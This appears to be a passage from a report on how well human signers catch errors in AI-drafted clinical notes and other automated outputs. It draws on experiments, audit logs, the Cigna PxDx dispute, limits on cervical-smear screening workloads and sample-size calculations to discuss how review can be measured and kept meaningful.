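| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 600 | 30 |
| Errors that pass | 400 | 70 |
| Value of one review | $60 | $3 |

Patients are much better off with the new version, even though the signer has become a worse reviewer. But a $10 review is no longer worth its cost, and wouldn't be even if the catch rate had stayed at 60%, because its value would then be $6. As the AI improves, having a person read everything becomes harder to justify, so an organisation should repeat its calculation after every major update.

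Because of the prevalence effect, experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Errors affected 22% of the drafts in the messaging experiment, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the flawed group's cases in the *NEJM AI* trial. Errors in real work are usually much rarer. But the simulations may also understate performance, because no patient was at risk and doctors may read more carefully when one is. The catch rates are therefore good evidence that competent people miss obvious errors, but they don't reliably predict what a particular hospital's signers would catch in routine work.

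Psychologists have had little success counteracting the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, which included having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also raised false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken the effect too.

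### Accountability, training and explanations

A rule that requires a signature assumes that people check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simulated cockpits. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their use of automation had no significant effect on their errors, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

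So accountability can help, but merely declaring someone accountable may not. A participant in an experiment expects to explain the work soon afterwards, whereas a doctor who signs a note faces at most a small chance of a lawsuit years later. The junior clinicians in the hallucination study caught no more errors when the clinical stakes were higher. Those stakes were simulated, but even reviewers who want to find errors may not know where to look.

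Every physician in the *NEJM AI* trial had taken the AI literacy course, as Sánchez notes, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to automation bias.

Some evidence suggests that practice at judging AI-written text helps, although it comes from students. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, randomly assigned 744 Chinese undergraduates to different ways of writing four reports with or without AI, and 639 finished. All of them then took tests without AI. Students who had practised judging AI-written text scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than both students whose own drafts the AI had judged and students who had used no AI. In one test,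 students had to find 12 errors planted in an AI-written report of about 1,200 words. The errors included invented references, faulty logic and conclusions that the evidence contradicted.

The gain from practice was modest, and Fan and Chang measured it immediately afterwards, so it may not last. Some students, particularly those who already tended to depend on the AI, had it do the evaluation they were supposed to do themselves. Students' satisfaction with their work was practically unrelated to how many errors they caught. A hospital will therefore learn little about how well signers catch errors in AI drafts by asking whether they feel confident reviewing them.

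Explanations may help a reviewer by letting them follow the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone.

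Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that such explanations help physicians find and correct the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. With the list of five, they followed the wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. Perhaps the step-by-step group did better because it followed correct advice more often, or because GPT-4 was right slightly more often in that format (80% of cases against 75%). The group's advantage remained significant after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right, but not when the team looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

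Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Novices are probably the easiest to mislead, so the result may not apply to senior doctors.

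An AI's explanation is also AI output and may not describe how the AI reached its answer. Linking each sentence of a note to the matching moment in the recording would in principle be more useful, because the signer could check the sentence against the recording, but none of these experiments tested such links.

### Newer models make different errors

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4o supplied the advice in the *NEJM AI* and hallucination studies, and AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A catch rate for planted errors measures the reader's performance, so it can still apply after a model is replaced, but only if the new model makes similar errors.

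Newer models make fewer errors of some kinds. The researcher who tracks invented legal citations attributes the recent decline in them mostly to better models. But Ashoo describes a 2026 study that compared medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and the much older GPT-3.5. It found adequate evidence for only 60% to 65% of what they wrote, with little difference between the models. If both findings hold more widely, newer models have reduced the errors that anyone can look up more than those that take expert judgement to detect.

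As with legal citations, a doctor can quickly confirm that a cited study exists, but needs longer to judge whether the AI has interpreted it correctly. Ashoo adds a third, harder step of deciding whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is real and every sentence is defensible.

Researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors to compare replies drafted by six commercial AI models with what physicians would write. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. A missing question is easy to overlook when the reply is polite and fluent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that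 physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would have spent writing the replies themselves.

For clinical notes, the best count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were wrongly left out of the notes. According to *For the record*, 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Newer models will have different rates, so an organisation should count the errors of the system it uses before it designs a test.

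### How to test an organisation's own signers

A hospital that wants to know how well its doctors check an AI scribe's notes could collect past drafts with their recordings, remove patients' names, and have two clinicians correct each draft against its recording. It could then add errors that its own scribe has made before to a few of the corrected drafts, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, offers a useful checklist of error types, including wrong facts, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions.

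The test should run on a separate copy of the software so that planted errors can't reach a real patient's record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes such an isolated platform for patient messages. Otherwise, conditions should match ordinary work as closely as possible. Signers should have their usual time and access to the recording, even if they rarely open it. They should know that some drafts may contain planted errors, but not how many or which. Errors should also be fairly rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously change how readily radiologists raise an alarm.

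Fan and Chang's scoring rules are worth copying. They wrote down in advance what was wrong with each planted passage, and gave no credit to a student who marked the right passage for an unrelated reason. This matters because counting every draft that Biro's physicians edited as a catch would have greatly overstated how many errors they found. Fan and Chang also counted false positives, which in a hospital would be sound passages that a signer makes worse. Experts sometimes reject good advice. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

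Imagine that 20 doctors each read 50 drafts, three of which contain an error: a wrong dose, an invented examination finding, or an omitted symptom. At three minutes a draft and $200 an hour, their time costs $10,000. The results might look like this:

| Planted error | Chances to catch it | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Invented finding | 20 | 11 | 55% |
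| Omitted symptom | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The overall 50% catch rate is misleading unless the three errors are equally common in real notes. Suppose the hospital counts the scribe's errors and finds that 70% are omissions, 20% are wrong doses and 10% are invented findings. The catch rate on real notes is then 0.70 × 15% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.10 × 55%, or 32%. If 2% of drafts contain errors and each catch saves $1,000, a review that costs $10 would break even at a 50% catch rate, but at 32% it saves an average of only $6.40.

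The hospital can also use the breakdown to decide what to change. Doctors are already good at catching wrong doses, so more training on doses would achieve little. To catch more omissions, the hospital might have doctors list the patient's main symptoms before they open the draft, or have software compare the note with the transcript. It could then repeat the test with different drafts. A control group of doctors who write notes from the same recordings without the scribe would show whether the draft makes doctors more likely to leave out a symptom.

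Sixty chances to catch an error are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. Even if every chance were independent, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%, and the range is wider in practice because the same doctors and drafts recur. The figures for individual doctors are much less precise. A doctor who catches half of all errors on average would catch all three of their errors one time in eight, and miss all three just as often. The hospital should therefore use the results to judge its approval rule, not to rank or punish its doctors. Doctors who expected to be ranked or punished would have reason to treat the test differently from their normal work.

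They may do that anyway, because people who know they are being tested tend to be more careful. The planted errors also appear in 6% of drafts, three times the 2% assumed for real work. The 32% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the hospital would need to plant errors in live work to find out by how much.

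## Use electronic records to tell whether anyone reviewed

A planted-error test takes many hours of doctors' time and covers only a few dozen drafts. A hospital's record system automatically logs every signature and can keep the AI's draft next to the signed note, at little extra cost. These records can often show that a note wasn't reviewed properly, but they can rarely confirm a proper review.

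### What an audit log records

Besides openings, changes and signatures, an audit log shows where each person logged in from and which parts of the chart they viewed or printed, as Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. Casual users of the system don't see it. The log for the cardiologist's note might contain these lines:

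| Time | Logged action |
|---|---|
| 16:42:05 | Opens the AI scribe's draft |
| 16:42:31 | Changes bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg |
| 16:42:58 | Signs the note |

The draft was open for 53 seconds. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, so she had time to read roughly 210 words. If the note has 400 words, she probably didn't read all of it. The log also has no record of her opening the pharmacy's list. If she attested that she compared every drug with that list, an auditor has good reason to ask how, although she may have had it on paper or in another system.

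Still, she may have remembered the conversation well enough to need only a glance. A colleague whose draft stayed open for four minutes may have read every line or spent the time on the phone. Tewfik and colleagues warn that vendors store different amounts of detail, that a log may be too coarse to reconstruct a complicated task, and that researchers have found inaccuracies in logs.

### Idle screens and work away from the screen

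Researchers who use logs have to guess when a doctor was working. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, analysed 15.9 million actions by 101 residents at Stanford's hospital. They counted the gap between one action and the next as time spent on the first action if it lasted five minutes or less. They left out longer gaps because they assumed the resident had stopped working.

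This is a sensible way to measure a day's work. More than 98% of the gaps fell within the cutoff, and raising it to as much as ten minutes typically changed the daily average of 5.4 hours by about half an hour. It is much less suitable for judging a single signature. A doctor who opens a draft, takes a phone call and signs after 4 minutes 50 seconds is credited with reviewing for that whole time, while one who reads attentively and signs after 5 minutes 10 seconds without clicking anything is credited with no review at all. A shorter cutoff would exclude more of the phone calls, but also more of the careful reading.

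Rotenstein and Molina (2024), in *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, comment on a log study of 79 emergency physicians. The logs gave a median of 6.8 minutes per patient visit, close to the 6.5 minutes found in an earlier study that observed physicians directly, so logs seem reasonably accurate on average. However, they capture only active use of the record and miss work at the bedside. Rotenstein and Molina also point out that a senior physician may only have to attest a junior's note, which lowers the measured time. A short time may therefore reflect a rule that requires little of signers.

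A short review time also matters less when the signer already knows the facts. Twenty seconds might be enough for the cardiologist to spot a wrong dose in the note of her own consultation. A supervisor who wasn't in the room would need longer because he would have to check the recording or the pharmacy's list. Whether the signer opened the source is therefore often better evidence of review than the time spent. But signers who know that managers count openings can easily open a recording without listening to it.

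### Audit logs in malpractice cases

Patients' lawyers already use logs to find out whether a supervisor was involved. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital*, a New York case that Tewfik and colleagues describe, the patient's side wanted the log to find out whether the attending emergency physician had reviewed the records before discharge, and the court agreed that they were entitled to it. In *Vargas v. Lee*, Jose Vargas lost his foot to gangrene after surgery, and his lawyers asked for the log to check whether anyone had altered or backdated the notes.

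The hospital objected, but the court ordered it to hand over the log for the period after the operation. Vargas won, although it is unclear how much the log contributed.

These requests can be expensive. In *Miller v. Sauberman*, entries from the same day were inconsistent about whether the patient had pressure ulcers. The court ordered the defendant to produce the log despite an estimated cost of $250,000. An organisation that plans to rely on its logs should find out in advance what its system stores and who can extract it.

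Lawyers can also argue about what a recorded time means, because the log doesn't show the reason for a delay. Tewfik and colleagues give the example of a note that a doctor finished late after an emergency. The defence might say that the doctor was busy with the patient, and the patient's lawyer might reply that the doctor wanted time to word the note carefully.

### How much clinicians change AI drafts

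Comparing each draft with the signed version shows what the signer changed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. After the health system refined its instructions to the AI, use rose from 12% to 20%.

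Staff preferred concise, informative drafts and may have ignored many others because of their style, so the low rate isn't evidence of careful review. The increase followed an attempt to improve the drafts, so it doesn't show that anyone became careless. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so anyone comparing acceptance rates needs to know whether they include unanswered messages.

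Clinicians differ a lot in how much they edit. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared drafts and final notes from 34,726 visits at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 207 clinicians into three groups:

| Group | Clinicians | Note sections with no change in the terms counted |
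|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity editors | 28 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 100% |

The measure can't show whether the four minimal editors were rubber-stamping, because Cho and colleagues counted lay and clinical terms, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". A clinician who corrected a dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg and changed nothing else would appear to have left the section alone. A high-intensity editor might rewrite every sentence and keep the wrong dose.

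*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to treat edits as caught errors. It examined edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 visits and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's source material didn't support. Such a change isn't necessarily wrong. The doctor may have added a recent test result that the AI never received, which improves the note but doesn't show that the doctor found a mistake in what the AI had written. Other edits only shorten the text or turn paragraphs into bullet points.

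The largest figure comes from a vendor, Knowtex. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) report on more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties, all using their company's software. Clinicians kept 97.99% of the drafts' content unedited, ranging from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology. Kang and Zhang call this measure "Effort Reduction".

Kang and Zhang acknowledge that high retention doesn't prove the drafts were good, and say the sign of rubber-stamping is high retention with almost no review time. But they don't report review times, and they withhold how the edits were spread across visits. They also say that readers can't tell substantive content from template text that clinicians never meant to change. Some of the retained text came from the patient's previous notes.

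Their formula also ignores additions, so it misses cases where a doctor corrects an omission. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness and the doctor types it in, the formula still counts 100% of the draft as kept.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Whether signers should be changing 2% or 20% of drafts depends on how many contain errors. In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes by running 142 consultations through them, which produced 565 notes. The team wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from existing research collections, including British recordings of clinicians with actors as patients.

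An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, proposed 13,678, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two AI models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript. They were instructed to reject a finding if they could defend doing so at all, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

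Some of these errors are dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe noted an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

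The 31.3% depends heavily on the strictness of the reviewers, which Fox and colleagues measured with a sample of 115 notes:

| Standard of review | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|
| Strict panel of AI models | 27.8% |
| The more lenient of its two main models alone, with the same strict instructions | 54.8% |
| The stricter model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

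Fox and colleagues don't claim that any of these is the true rate. Two clinicians checked a small number of findings and upheld nearly all of those the panel had accepted, but they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. This suggests doctors' own standards are closer to the lenient end, unless clinicians tend to agree with whatever an auditor flags.

The audit is a limited guide to hospitals. The scribes had no access to patient records, and having it might have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the overall rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. No clinician signed the notes as part of real care, so the audit measures the errors that reach signers but not how many they catch.

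### A limit on the catch rate

Together, the error rate and the share of drafts signed unchanged limit how good the review can have been. Let E be the share of drafts that contain an error that matters, and U the share that signers approve unchanged. Nobody can correct a draft without changing it. The drafts in which signers caught an error are therefore at most the ones they changed, a share of 1 − U. Dividing by the share of wrong drafts gives

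catch rate ≤ (1 − U) / E

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and signers change 100 drafts and approve the other 900 unchanged. They caught at most 100 of the 300 faulty drafts, or 33%, and let at least 200 pass. This is the same upper limit that the override rate gave earlier, and the true rate could again be zero if none of the changes fixed an error. A hospital can calculate the limit from stored drafts and an audit of their errors.

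The result depends on what counts as an error. With Fox and colleagues' three rates, the highest possible catch rates would be:

| Drafts signed unchanged | 27.8% wrong | 54.8% wrong | 96.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No limit | 91% | 52% |
| 90% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 98% | 7% | 4% | 2% |

Under the most lenient standard for counting errors, a limit as low as 10% may only mean that signers left trivial flaws alone. The organisation should first decide which errors it expects signers to correct, then count those. Both rates must come from the same drafts. The organisation must also count a draft as changed if the signer discarded it and wrote their own note, or the limit will be too low.

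The limit is useless when signers edit most drafts. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians left only 14.9% of AI-drafted notes unedited, so by the formula they could have caught every error even if half the notes were wrong. An organisation that knows which drafts were wrong can calculate a tighter limit from those drafts alone. In the patient-message experiment, 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at most 55% to 65% could have caught its error, but no more than 35% caught any one error.

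Knowtex's 97.99% can't be used as U in the formula, because it is the share of content that clinicians kept, while U is the share of drafts they left unchanged. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts of 500 words each. Clinicians who keep 97.99% of the content delete or rewrite about 10,000 of the 500,000 words. They might change ten words in every draft, in which case U is zero and the formula sets no limit on the share of errors they caught. Or they might completely rewrite 20 drafts and leave 980 alone. U is then 98%, and if 30% of the drafts were wrong, the signers caught at most 7% of the errors. Knowtex could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the share of drafts that clinicians signed without any content edit or addition, together with an error count from the same drafts.

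### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

The best-known dispute over time-stamped approvals concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, a news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list, it sends the claim to a company doctor. The denial becomes final when the doctor approves it.

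According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

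Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In an undated fact sheet, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, that the software only matches codes and uses no AI, and that patients have already had the treatment. It also says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

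In court, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the doctors could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The lawyers didn't offer another average time.

Part of the disagreement is about what a review should include. A few seconds might be enough for a doctor to confirm that two codes don't match, though the software has already done that. Judging whether the patient needed the test takes more information than the codes contain, however long the doctor spends on them. One patient in ProPublica's article appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. An outside doctor read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

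Neither ProPublica's article nor Cigna's fact sheet gives the rate at which Cigna doctors refused to approve denials the software had proposed, which would be the most useful number. Appeals can't replace it, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

The litigation hasn't settled the facts, but it shows that whoever keeps the records of a review has a large advantage in a dispute about it. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that three of the six named patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that each PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients' files contained none. The patients suspected that Cigna didn't always disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence for this.

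The judge let some claims proceed, including claims that Cigna breached its duty to members of its health plans. As of 24 August 2026, no trial had tested the 1.2-second figure. By then, two of the named patients remained in the case and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

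### Judges and radiologists

Judges who approve search warrants leave similar records. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley studied more than 33,000 warrant reviews in Utah, where police apply to judges electronically. Judges approved about 98% of the applications. The median review took three minutes, and in one case in ten the judge opened, reviewed and approved the application within a minute.

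Three minutes could be enough to review a short, routine application, and we can't tell from the approval rate alone how many weak applications were approved. The fastest approvals are the most worrying, because a judge can read only about 240 words in a minute. Comparing each review time with the application's length would identify applications the judge could not have read in full.

Approving something without opening it is much clearer evidence that the person didn't review it. In 2011, a federal jury in Atlanta convicted a radiologist of fraud for signing reports on scans he hadn't looked at. Technicians had prepared tens of thousands of these reports, and the hospitals believed a doctor had read the images. The radiologist was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

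One conviction doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests a simple way to check. If a radiology system logs when images are opened separately from when reports are signed, a hospital can list the reports signed by someone who never opened the images. It should then rule out innocent explanations, such as a second workstation that keeps its own log. This search would still miss a radiologist who opened every scan for one second. The same method would work for AI scribes if the approval rule required signers to open the recording.

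### Did review get worse, or was it always thin?

If signers approve almost everything in seconds, a manager will want to know whether they used to be more careful. If they were, fatigue or habit may be the cause. If they never reviewed properly, they probably had too little time, information or reason to do so under the rule. Finding out requires tracking the same signers for months and knowing which outputs were wrong, and there is little evidence that includes both.

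Yu and colleagues followed the same code reviewers over time but couldn't tell whether the code had improved. In Anthropic's test of command approvals and the English study of breast-screening sessions, the researchers knew the errors but looked only at single sessions, not months of routine work. The catch rate fell within a session for the testers but not for the screening readers. We also can't learn much from the large sets of AI-drafted notes about whether clinicians changed over time, because Cho and colleagues sorted clinicians by their average editing, and Kang and Zhang combined more than six months of visits into one figure.

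Several cases suggest that review can be poor from the start. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in the session, and the physicians in the patient-message experiment missed most of the errors in a set of only 18 messages. The former Cigna executive who led the creation of PxDx told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse ever reviewed those denials. Reviewers elsewhere may have become less careful over time, but a manager shouldn't assume that signers were once diligent and only need reminding.

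An organisation can't tell from logs alone whether its reviewers have become less careful, because review times can fall for other reasons. The English readers sped up during a session without missing more cancers. The organisation would learn more by planting errors of similar difficulty in each period, starting when signers first use the system, and comparing the same people's catch rates over time. A rate that stays at 30% from the start indicates that review was always thin, while a fall from 70% to 30% indicates that it got worse.

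To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, the organisation would need to give signers about 90 chances to catch a planted error in each period, and more if the same few signers account for most of those chances. It should also record every software update, since updates could change the catch rate too.

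## Keep the review real as volume grows

Signers who once caught errors may stop catching them because they run out of time. Suppose an AI system produces 200 outputs a day and a proper check of each takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 16.7 hours. A signer with seven hours a day for checking can check 84 outputs and leaves 116, so 580 are waiting after five days.

The number of signers needed is

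outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each signer has per day

which is 1,000 ÷ 420, or 2.4. An organisation with only one signer can add more, ask for fewer signatures, or accept less review of each output. Three signers could check everything in about five and a half hours each, at a cost of $3,333 a day if their time costs $200 an hour. One signer could check the riskiest 84 outputs and let the other 116 go out unsigned. Or one signer could approve all 200 by spending 2.1 minutes on each. An organisation that never decides will probably drift into the last arrangement, because managers notice a backlog but not a skimmed output.

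### The limit on cervical smears

Laboratories that read Pap tests (cervical smears) had this problem in the 1980s. Technicians called cytotechnologists search each slide for abnormal cells, and most slides have none. In 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* exposed cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

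California law already barred laboratories from asking technicians to read more than 75 slides a day, but many laboratories got around the limit by paying per slide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*. Technicians could then "volunteer" to read more. State officials complained that technicians at one laboratory, Central Pathology, were each reading more than 100 slides a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Measure on Pap Smear Standards Advances* reports that 143 slides, 13% of those at issue, had wrongly received the all-clear.

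Federal rules under a 1988 law on laboratory standards, published in the eCFR, limit each person who screens slides to 100 in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. They must spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide, and someone who screens for four hours may read at most 50. The laboratory must also set a limit for each screener based on their accuracy and reconsider it every six months. The rules forbid using the 100-slide maximum as a performance target.

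Some states are stricter. California later limited screeners to 80 slides a day, and the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, has proposed the same limit for cervical slides.

The number 100 did not come from an experiment. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original limits had no scientific backing, but she still considers them one of the main reasons quality has improved since 1988. Her judgement is hard to test because laboratories also adopted better slide preparation, computer-assisted screening and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

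Enforcement was weak too. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their "personal" limit. When someone exceeds their limit, the laboratory has to rescreen all of that day's slides, but Bredt had never seen a laboratory discover such a breach itself. He blamed paper forms that make it tedious to compare slide counts with hours worked. An organisation that reviews AI outputs on a computer can avoid this problem, since the software can stop sending a signer work once they reach the limit.

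### What happens when screeners speed up

The best evidence for a workload limit comes from a small study of software-assisted screening. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three cytotechnologists in Indianapolis for eight weeks. The software picked out 22 spots on each slide. If the screener found nothing wrong in those spots, they could pass the slide; otherwise they had to examine all of it. They worked first at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards a target about 15% higher. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

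| | Usual pace | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Known misses, as a share of abnormal slides found | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in misses, from 11 slides to 21, could be due to chance. The paper also reports 300 abnormal slides in the final phase, but the three screeners' counts add up to 267. Those are 9.7% and 8.6% of the 3,107 slides, and if the higher figure is right, the fall could be due to chance as well.

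In interviews afterwards, two of the screeners said they had used timers to keep up their pace. All three said they had begun to dismiss subtle changes that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty that they were thinking less about the patients, and said they could not work like this routinely. The English mammogram readers also sped up, without missing more cancers, but nobody had given them a target.

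The regulator had meanwhile doubled the limit for screening with this software to 200 slides a day. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that the trial behind that decision relied on extrapolation. Its highest average, 230 slides a day, was extrapolated from someone who screened for only 4.5 hours a day and so actually screened about 129 slides. Since 2010, a slide has counted as half a slide if the screener checks only the spots chosen by the software, and as one and a half if it also needs a full examination.

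Elsheikh (2015) summarises a review of studies that compared this software with unaided screening. The software could help screeners find more of the serious abnormalities when they screened up to about 100 slides a day. Above 103 slides a day, laboratories had used the software to screen faster, and it no longer helped them find more of these abnormalities.

The American Society of Cytopathology therefore recommends a laboratory average of at most 70 slides a day by the new count, and at most seven hours of screening with proper breaks. It also recommends examining at least 15% of slides in full, because that share tends to fall when people hurry. A hospital could set a similar minimum for AI scribes, for example on the share of notes for which the signer opens the recording.

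### Checking a share of the work again

The same federal rules require a second person to rescreen at least 10% of the cases a cytotechnologist has called negative before the laboratory reports the results. The selection must include some random cases and some from women at higher risk. A supervisor already confirms every abnormal result, so rescreening looks for abnormalities missed in the negative cases, which nobody would otherwise check.

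Rescreening a random 10% sample catches few missed cases. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds only 30% of missed cases. If a laboratory has wrongly cleared 100 women, the sample would include about ten of them, and the second reader would find about three. Adding women at higher risk catches more, but the sample is mainly useful for measuring a screener's performance.

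Wales chose a quick second look at every negative slide instead. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, explains that research had found a 60-second check of all slides as good at preventing missed cases as a normal-speed check of 10%. Rechecking a tenth of slides for five minutes each takes an average of 30 seconds per negative slide, so the Welsh method takes about twice as long. At least two Welsh laboratories tested the quick check by adding slides they knew were abnormal.

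### Planting errors in daily work

A test taken outside normal work may not show how people perform on a busy afternoon. In the first national test of people who read Pap smears, failure rates ranged from 9% to 41% among groups of staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How*. Moriarty told Paxton that such tests use unusually clear slides and mostly make people better at taking tests.

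Airports test security officers while they work. Some X-ray systems can superimpose a stored image of a gun or a bomb on the scan of a real bag, then tell the officer that it was a test and whether they caught it. The test images measure the officers' catch rate. They also make threats more common, which should help officers notice real ones. However, the remedy that worked in the laboratory used bursts of targets, so occasional test images may be too few.

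A good score on test images also doesn't prove that the whole checkpoint works, because officers also have to search people and bags, which test images don't measure. In 2015, US news media reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

### How many errors to plant and how many outputs to sample

If signers catch a share s of n planted errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

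1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when s is 50%. Setting it to 10 percentage points gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10², or about 96. A team that catches 48 of 96 planted errors therefore has a true catch rate between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, or 384.

Planted errors measure how well signers catch mistakes. To learn how many real errors are going out, the organisation has to check a random sample of outputs thoroughly. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.

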